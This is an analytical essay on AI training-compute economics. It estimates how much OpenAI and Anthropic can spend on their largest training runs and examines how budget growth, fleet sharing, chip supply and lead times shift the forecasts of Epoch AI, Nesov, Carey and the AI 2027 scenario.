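OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in the company's court case with Elon Musk in May 2026 that it expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year, according to Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026). Epoch AI infers that research took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Final runs took about 10% of research compute at OpenAI in 2024 and nearly 23% at MiniMax, so a range of 10% to 25% is reasonable:

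$50 billion × 0.5 × 0.10 = $2.5 billion

$50 billion × 0.5 × 0.25 = $6.25 billion

If OpenAI can pay the $50 billion bill, it could spend this much on final runs without raising separate money for them. But the sum covers all of the year's final runs. GPT-4.5's final run accounted for about four fifths of the 2024 total, and at the same proportion the largest single run would cost $2 billion to $5 billion.

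Lohn and Musser thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend $13.25 billion, the cost of the search for the Higgs boson, on one model. OpenAI could in principle pay that much, since it is 26.5% of the company's planned budget for 2026. But it is also 53% of the half that goes to research, more than five times the share that final runs took in 2024. Lohn and Musser's judgment about the near term has held up, as no known run has cost nearly that much. They did not, however, account for a company that ordinarily spends almost four times that sum on computing each year.

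There also have to be enough chips for the budget to rent. At $2.35 an hour, the March 2026 rate for a one-year H100 rental, $2.5 billion buys about 1.06 billion chip-hours. Over 122 days, the length assumed for GPT-4.5's run, a run of that size would need about 363,000 H100s, and the $6.25 billion run would need about 908,000. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus II, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Either run could therefore fit on one site, though not necessarily one of OpenAI's.

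At 35% utilization, those chip-hours come to between 1.3 × 10^27 and 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP, or six to fourteen times the same estimate for GPT-4.5. On the CSET trend, runs would have reached this size between February and June 2023. Even with a $50 billion budget, the company is more than three years behind that trend, and the gap is widening.

Under the budget formula, Carey's 2018 forecast looks too optimistic about money. Carey assumed one experiment could use a company's whole research budget of $20 billion. If a final run gets 10% to 25% of that, the limit falls to between $2 billion and $5 billion. In the delay formula, this means *k* is below 1, and the stall comes 8 to 17 months earlier at Carey's growth rates of tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey's forecast would have been worse if it had accounted for how laboratories share their fleets.

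### How fast the budgets have grown

The result depends most on the $50 billion budget, which nobody in 2018 or 2022 had reason to expect. According to Brockman, OpenAI spent about $30 million on compute in 2017. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The revenue figures below, up to 2025, are from Anthropic's stock-market filing, as reported by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

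| Year | OpenAI, compute | Anthropic, compute | Anthropic, revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $30 million | | |
| 2023 | No figure | $433 million | $41 million |
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | About $2.8 billion | $386 million |
| 2025 | $16–17 billion | $6.8 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 2026 | $50 billion (planned) | $39.5 billion (third quarter, annualized) | $67.8 billion (third quarter, annualized) |

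Anthropic's 2024 figure is the least certain. It is based on reports, which Epoch AI cites, that Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's.

OpenAI's bill has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2017 and about 2.7-fold a year since 2024. Its data-center capacity grew faster, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Anthropic's bill has grown about fourfold a year. The filing shows a similar rate over a shorter period. EconoTimes reports a bill of $2.334 billion for the first half of 2025, about a quarter of what it was a year later.

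Some of the recent growth in Anthropic's compute spending comes from higher prices. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that compute costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third. At the 30% premium assumed earlier for short-term contracts, about 12% of the third-quarter compute bill bought no extra computing. The company expects to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term supply as its dedicated data centers open.

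OpenAI's $50 billion was a planned figure, and the company may have spent more. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. Cash burn is how much a company's spending exceeds the money coming in, so it doesn't show the size of the compute bill. If the bill came to $60 billion, the affordable range would be $3 billion to $7.5 billion. OpenAI has also raised its longer-range projection for its total compute bill, from the figure of around $600 billion it gave investors in February to $856 billion in a July presentation, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

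### Costs racing a growing budget

If the budget grows *b* times a year while the cost of a run grows *g* times, the delay formula becomes:

delay in years = ln *k* / (ln *g* − ln *b*)

Even if the budget triples every year, the CSET trend still hits the limit quickly. Some accounting errors, such as comparing the purchase price of a cluster with a budget for rent, overstate the cost of the run relative to the budget by a factor *k*. Correcting a *k* of 2 delays the limit by 6.2 months, compared with 3.4 months under a fixed budget. Correcting a *k* of 16 delays it by 2.1 years, compared with 13.6 months.

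At present growth rates, the formula gives much longer delays, and they are much less reliable. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year and the budget triples, a *k* of 2 delays the stall by four and a half years and a *k* of 16 delays it by eighteen. If costs grow only 2.4-fold, the budget grows faster than they do and the stall never comes under any accounting. The uncertainty in either growth rate is larger than the gap between them, so a forecaster can get almost any date by choosing rates within the plausible range. Nor can a budget triple every year for eighteen years, since one that started at $50 billion would pass the present annual output of the United States in less than six.

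This is why the same correction can look trivial to one forecaster and decisive to another. If the budget is fixed and the cost of runs is rising steeply, halving the cost of a run delays a stall by only a few months. If the budget is growing almost as fast as the cost, any fixed advantage delays a stall by years, but mostly because the budget is growing.

### Dividing the forecast error

None of the stall forecasts predicted a laboratory's compute budget, so dividing the error among its causes requires an imaginary forecaster. Suppose that in 2023 this forecaster estimates the largest run Anthropic will be able to afford in the third quarter of 2026, and assumes that the compute bill stays at $433 million and that chips get no cheaper. The forecast then misses by:

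error = price basis × change in fleet share × cheaper chips × growth in spending

Spending grew 91-fold, and chip performance per dollar grew 49% a year, or about 3.5-fold over the period. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether final runs now take a larger share of its fleet, so the central case holds that share constant. The price basis contributes a factor of 2 if the forecaster used rent, or 16 if they used the full purchase cost.

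Because the causes multiply, the table compares their logarithms, which add. On this scale, a factor of 4 counts twice as much as a factor of 2.

| Cause | Factor | Share of error, run priced at rent | Share of error, run priced at purchase cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price basis | 2 or 16 | 11% | 32% |
| Change in fleet share | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Cheaper chips | 3.5 | 19% | 15% |
| Growth in total spending | 91 | 70% | 53% |

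The forecaster who used rent would be wrong by a factor of about 640, and the one who used purchase cost by a factor of about 5,100. Both columns overstate how much the accounting explains, because Anthropic rents its chips, so a rental price needed no correction, and because moving from purchase cost to rent divides the cost of the three-month run by 9, not 16.

Several of the inputs are disputable. Tenants may not have gained 3.5-fold from cheaper chips, since an H100 rented for about $3 an hour in 2023 and $3.28 in September 2026. If chips became no cheaper to rent, growth in spending accounts for 87% of the first forecaster's error and the price basis for 13%. If final runs rose from 10% to 25% of research compute, the change in share accounts for 12% of the error and growth in spending for 61%. Removing the 30% premium on short-term compute barely changes the results.

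Assuming a flat budget has a larger effect. A forecaster who expected Anthropic's bill to double every year would have been wrong about spending by a factor of 10 instead of 91. Spending would then account for 55% of the error, cheaper chips for 29% and the price basis for 16%.

The length of the forecast matters even more, because a pricing mistake happens once and growth compounds. OpenAI's bill grew 7.4-fold between 2024 and 2026, while the share going to research fell from 74% to about half. If a forecaster priced runs at rent, growth in spending still explains 64% of the error over those two years, and the falling research share offsets 13%. If the forecaster used purchase cost, the price basis explains 54% and growth in spending 39%. With spending tripling every year, growth outweighs a twofold pricing error in less than eight months and a sixteenfold error in two and a half years.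 Over the nine years since 2017, growth in spending explains more than half of the error, whether runs are priced at rent or at purchase cost.

### Why spending growth and sharing overlap

Customers fund much of the growth in spending by paying to use the shared fleet, though the table treats that growth as separate from sharing. The part of the 91-fold increase that comes from sharing therefore depends on what Anthropic would have spent without those customers.

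Customers' payments can't easily explain the early growth. In 2023 Anthropic spent more than ten times its revenue on compute. From 2023 to 2025, it took in about $5 billion in revenue and spent about $10 billion on compute, so investors had to supply at least half of the compute bill even if all the revenue went to compute. But Parekh calculates that Anthropic's compute spending per dollar of revenue fell from $2.51 in the first quarter of 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026.

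Sharing explains roughly 11% to 81% of the error of the forecaster who used rent, depending on how much of the growth in spending is attributed to customers. The low figure counts only the price basis. Adding the growth after 2025, when customers' payments overtook the compute bill, raises it to 38%, and adding all the growth since 2023 raises it to 81%. The 38% figure fits the accounts best, but it depends on a single company and a sharp dividing line between years.

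OpenAI's accounts would support a lower figure, because its revenue has stayed below its compute bill. Revenue covered about half of the bill in 2024 and roughly three quarters in 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026, still less than the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute.

Investors' money also depends on customers. Anthropic's shareholders hoped for later sales, and the lenders behind the nearly $50 billion of debt that Epoch AI identified relied on rent they expected customers to fund. A laboratory with no prospect of customers would probably have raised far less, though nobody can say how much less. But laboratories couldn't have attracted those customers without the models that their research produced.

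Renting also lets OpenAI's fleet grow faster than it could if OpenAI had to buy the capacity with the same money, so even the price basis is not fully separate from spending. Some forecasters cited by Epoch AI expect OpenAI to have 5 to 6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. At $38 billion a gigawatt, Epoch AI's estimate for a typical data center and its equipment, buying the additional 3.1 to 4.1 gigawatts would cost $118 billion to $156 billion, compared with a planned compute bill of $50 billion for the year.

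Customers' payments may not keep growing at the same rate. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, but the compute bill rose by more than $4 billion, leaving less than $1.4 billion of the increase for everything else.

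Growth in spending also raises chip prices. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of the 30% rise in chip-hour prices in early 2026. At $2 an hour, renting the $4 billion cluster for three months costs about 1.75 times the run's share of the purchase cost. At September's price of $3.28, it costs 2.9 times that share. A forecaster who used market rents would need a larger *k* in 2026 than in 2024 to convert rent to an owner's cost, partly because the laboratories' budgets had grown.

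## How far a larger share of the fleet can carry training

A lab whose budget stops growing can still train a larger model by giving the final training run a larger share of its chips. Final runs took only about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, so there seems to be plenty of room to raise that share. But the share can't exceed 100%, so raising it can provide only a limited, one-time increase in training compute.

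### From 7% to half of the fleet

Suppose a laboratory raises final runs from 7% of its compute to 50%. Its largest run can then be about seven times as big. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, the delay formula shows how long the extra share lasts:

ln(50 / 7) / ln 5 = 1.2 years

Giving final runs the entire fleet would allow a 14-fold increase, or 1.7 years of growth. After that, runs can grow only as fast as the fleet does.

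The other uses have to shrink by a total of 43 percentage points. If OpenAI had cut them in proportion in 2024, experiments and other research would have fallen from 67% of its compute to 36%. Serving customers would have fallen from 26% to 14%, so OpenAI would have had to turn away nearly half of its customers' usage.

Fitting all of this into one run is harder still, because a run lasts only part of the year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024. A fleet that grows steadily at that rate does about half of the year's work in the last four months, so a run that used half of the year's compute in those four months would need every chip. GPT-4.5's run used perhaps 63,000 H100s, about a sixth of the 386,000 H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2024.

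Giving training a larger share of the fleet can sustain the growth of training runs for longer if the fleet is also growing. If the fleet triples every year while runs grow fivefold, the share takes 3.8 years to rise from 7% to 50%, compared with 1.2 years if the fleet stays the same size.

Cutting experiments also makes the final run less productive. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat a model's ability as a function of its training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, *A*, which is how much a given amount of compute achieves. Experimental compute, *E*, drives algorithmic efficiency, and over time:

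growth rate of *A* = (λ / β) × growth rate of *E*

λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Their estimates imply that research compute and algorithmic efficiency both grow a little more than threefold a year, so λ / β is close to 1. Algorithmic efficiency therefore ends up roughly proportional to experimental compute. If all 43 percentage points came from experiments, leaving experiments with 24% of the fleet, efficiency would end up at 36% of its level without the shift. The sevenfold gain would then shrink to about 2.6-fold. Whitfill and colleagues expect most of such an adjustment to take only months.

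This model assumes that compute, rather than researchers' time, limits progress. When λ / β equals 1, the best split in the model is even between experiments and final runs, yet OpenAI gave other research nine times as much compute as final runs. OpenAI may have judged that experiments were worth more than the model implies. If so, cutting them would also slow progress more than the model implies.

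### The rest of the world's chips

A laboratory can also take chips from everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, they start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples, so their share grows by a third each year:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4/3)^*t*

In the illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic hold 40% of the fleet after about two and a half years, roughly 80% after five, and 100% after 5.6. From then on, they could grow only as fast as chip makers expand production. The five leading developers together probably used 38% of the fleet at the end of 2025. If all five grew at the rate illustrated for OpenAI and Anthropic, they would be using the whole fleet in less than three and a half years.

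These dates depend on a small difference between two uncertain growth rates. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, OpenAI and Anthropic would take 8.4 years to absorb all of it.

Slower chip production would bring the date forward. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about European AI policy, projects that growth in world compute will slow from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031. World capacity would rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. The main limit on growth is the supply of EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The forecast assumes around 700 of them by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could produce 390 to 430 gigawatts' worth between 2026 and 2031.

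OpenAI and Anthropic had about 3.3 gigawatts between them at the end of 2025. If their combined capacity tripled every year, as OpenAI's has, they would need all 370 gigawatts by the spring of 2030. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, roughly the rate OpenAI's internal forecast implies through 2027, they would need all of it by early 2031.

Taking a larger share also costs money, because other companies have reserved much of the remaining compute under long-term contracts. A lab may have to buy out the current user, as Anthropic in effect did when it rented Colossus 1.

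Once the laboratories hold nearly all the world's AI chips, quadrupling their compute each year would require world spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double each year, even if chips get cheaper. Epoch AI suggests this spending might be $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling it every year would take it to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of present US output. Sharing chips can't postpone this spending limit, just as it can't postpone Lohn and Musser's GDP limit, though Epoch AI thinks AI could if it greatly accelerated economic growth. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop when the laboratories reach the limit, because flat spending would keep adding chips for years.

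### How much of the world's supply one run could use

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that a single training run spread across many sites could gather 10% to 40% of the available chips or power. Its central figure multiplies two shares:

33% of the supply for the leading company × 80% of that company's chips for the run = 26%

The 80% figure assumes that a company uses as much compute to run this year's models as it used to train them, and that training compute then grows fourfold. Next year, training would use four chips for every one that serves the existing models, or 80% of the total. That split leaves no compute for experiments, which took two thirds of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

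The 33% figure is also high because it counts Google's whole stock of chips at the start of 2024, though DeepMind probably uses less than half of Google's fleet. Even OpenAI had only 11% of the world total at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI expected the supply of chips in 2030 to allow 100 million H100-equivalents for one run, enough for 9 × 10^29 FLOP. If a laboratory had 11% of the world's chips and put a sixth of them into the run, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, the run would use only about 7 million. A run that kept to the trend of fourfold yearly growth would need almost 20 million in 2030, so a laboratory with OpenAI's share of the world's chips would have to put about half of its chips into the run.

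The chips also need much faster links than most sites have. Epoch AI assumes links of 4 to 20 petabits a second between data centers by 2030, at least 20,000 times as fast as the best links between training and serving sites that Gao and colleagues describe. Epoch AI considers such links affordable for a run that costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but a company would have to build them.

### Lead times

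Building a fleet takes longer as the fleet gets bigger. Epoch AI estimates how long a developer must wait at each scale of investment:

| Investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
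| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4–5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI argues that longer lead times slow growth because investors prefer to see returns from one expansion before they pay for the next. In mid-2025 OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

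A simple calculation gives about the same delay. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little over five yearly increases of 2.2 times, and each makes the wait about four months longer than the one before. If each step starts only after the previous one has finished, the added waits are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, or five years in total.

The assumption that investors wait for results is the weak point. Anthropic's lenders, for example, arranged much of their money before the company's revenue jumped. Construction can also go faster, as when xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. Epoch AI accepts that the effect could be smaller than its best guess. In OpenAI's spending projection, which Whitfill and colleagues use, the company's compute grows at about the past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward.

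Epoch AI expected lead times to slow the growth of the fleet before they slowed the growth of the largest run. Laboratories could keep increasing the size of their runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute. If the fleet kept tripling each year, the share used for final runs would rise from 7% to 12% after one year and 19% after two, a much smaller increase than going to 50%.

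In 2025, the largest run's share of the fleet probably fell instead. OpenAI's fleet quadrupled again, but AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that no leading company had trained a substantially larger model than GPT-4.5 by early 2026. The estimate is very uncertain because companies publish so little about their runs. GPT-4.5's 63,000 chips would have been less than 4% of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025. If the estimate is right, companies have more room to enlarge a run than they had in 2024, because they used their new chips for other things.

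### Nesov's training systems

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, has projected the cost of the systems that train the largest models. A system of 100,000 H100s cost $4–5 billion in 2024. The data center in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI is the tenant, would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026 and cost $22–28 billion. At this growth rate of about 2.35-fold a year, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

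Nesov thought that $140 billion was barely plausible and that $770 billion probably wasn't, unless AI had become far more useful by then. If spending stopped growing, the compute of the largest systems would grow only as fast as chips got cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years.

This projection counts the full price of the system as a training cost. Nesov assumes runs of about three and a half months, which is 7% of a system's four-year life. If the price is spread evenly over that life, one run would cost about $10 billion on the $140 billion system and about $56 billion on the $770 billion system. With system costs growing 2.35-fold a year, training would reach any given cost limit 3.1 years later if only the run's share is counted.

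But Nesov asked whether a company could assemble the system at all. That depends on the budget for the fleet the system belongs to, not on this smaller charge.

Anthropic's TPU lease costs about $8 billion a year for $35 billion of equipment. On similar terms, the 2028 system would rent for roughly $32 billion a year, less than the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The 2030 system would rent for about $176 billion a year.

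In later estimates, Nesov treats the training system as part of a larger fleet. A 2028 model would use 3 of a company's 10 gigawatts, and a 2029 model 5 of 17. If the training system takes 30% of the compute bill, the 2030 system requires a bill of about $590 billion. The date at which the system's rent outgrows its 30% depends on how fast OpenAI's $50 billion bill grows:

| Yearly growth in the compute bill after 2026 | Training system outgrows its share in |
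|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2028 |
| 1.85-fold | 2030 |
| 2-fold | 2032 |

If the bill kept growing at its recent rate of about 2.7-fold a year, the system would never outgrow its share, but the bill would pass $2.6 trillion in 2030. Counting the rest of the fleet can therefore move the predicted date of Nesov's slowdown earlier or later, depending on the budget.

### The shares in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. Its compute supplement, Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, builds each training run from explicit shares. World compute grows 2.25-fold a year, and the leading company's share of it rises from about 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% at the end of 2027. Multiplying the company's share by the part it gives to training shows how much of the world's compute each fictional model uses:

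| Model and training period | Company's share of world compute | Training's share of the company's compute | Run's share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0, October 2024 to May 2025 | 6% | 40% | 2.4% |
| Agent-1, July 2025 to February 2026 | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| Agent-2, April 2026 to March 2027 | 14% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Agent-3, March to August 2027 | 16% | 24% | 3.8% |
| Agent-4, August to December 2027 | 18% | 20% | 3.6% |

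No training run in the scenario uses more than 5% of the world's compute, compared with the 26% that Epoch AI thought possible. The runs grow because the fleet grows, even though training's share of the company's compute falls by half. That share falls because experiments grow from 4% of the company's compute in 2024 to 35% at the end of 2027. Experiments also displace customers, whose share falls from 33% to 13%.

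OpenAI had about 11% of world compute at the end of 2025, so its share has so far risen slightly faster than Dean assumed. Dean also projects that OpenAI and Anthropic will together hold 31% at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's illustration, counted from the end of 2025, gives 36% by then.

Dean's 40% share for training in 2024 isn't directly comparable with the 7% that final runs took at OpenAI, because Dean counts every training run, including attempts that never lead to a release. But Dean's shares for experiments (4%) and synthetic data (20%) add up to only 24%, which is hard to reconcile with the two thirds of OpenAI's compute that went to research outside its final runs.

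The 2025 results point to the same problem. AI Futures Project's review found that compute had grown mostly as predicted, except possibly for the largest training run. It had predicted that Agent-1 would be trained with 4 × 10^27 FLOP by February 2026, more than ten times what GPT-4.5 probably took.

### Which dates would move

Of these forecasts, only Nesov's original projection treats the training system as a standalone purchase throughout. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis does so in discussing whether developers will pay hundreds of billions of dollars for the cluster that a 2030 run needs, but its estimate of physical supply allows for competitors and customers. The other forecasts start from a fleet.

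| Forecast | What sets the limit | Effect of correcting the shares or the price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | World supply of chips in 2030 | Growth on trend ends about a year sooner at the shares OpenAI has used |
| Nesov, original projection | Purchase price of one training system | 3.1 years later if the run pays only for its own months, but earlier or later when compared with a fleet budget |
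| Dean, 2025 | World compute and a company's shares | Agent-2 comes up to 11 months later if training gets 7% |
| Epoch AI, on lead times | Time needed to build a laboratory's fleet | None |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | World spending on AI chips and data centers | None |

The effect on Dean's forecast is an upper limit because the categories differ. Cutting training's share from 36% to 7% makes Agent-2 about five times smaller, which is slightly less than the roughly sixfold yearly growth of the scenario's runs.

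Training gets a larger share of the fleet in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis and in Dean's forecast than it has at OpenAI. Correcting the shares makes large runs arrive later or reach their limit sooner. A laboratory could still match the larger shares for one exceptional run, but it would have to run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers for several months, and its next run could grow only as much as the fleet did.
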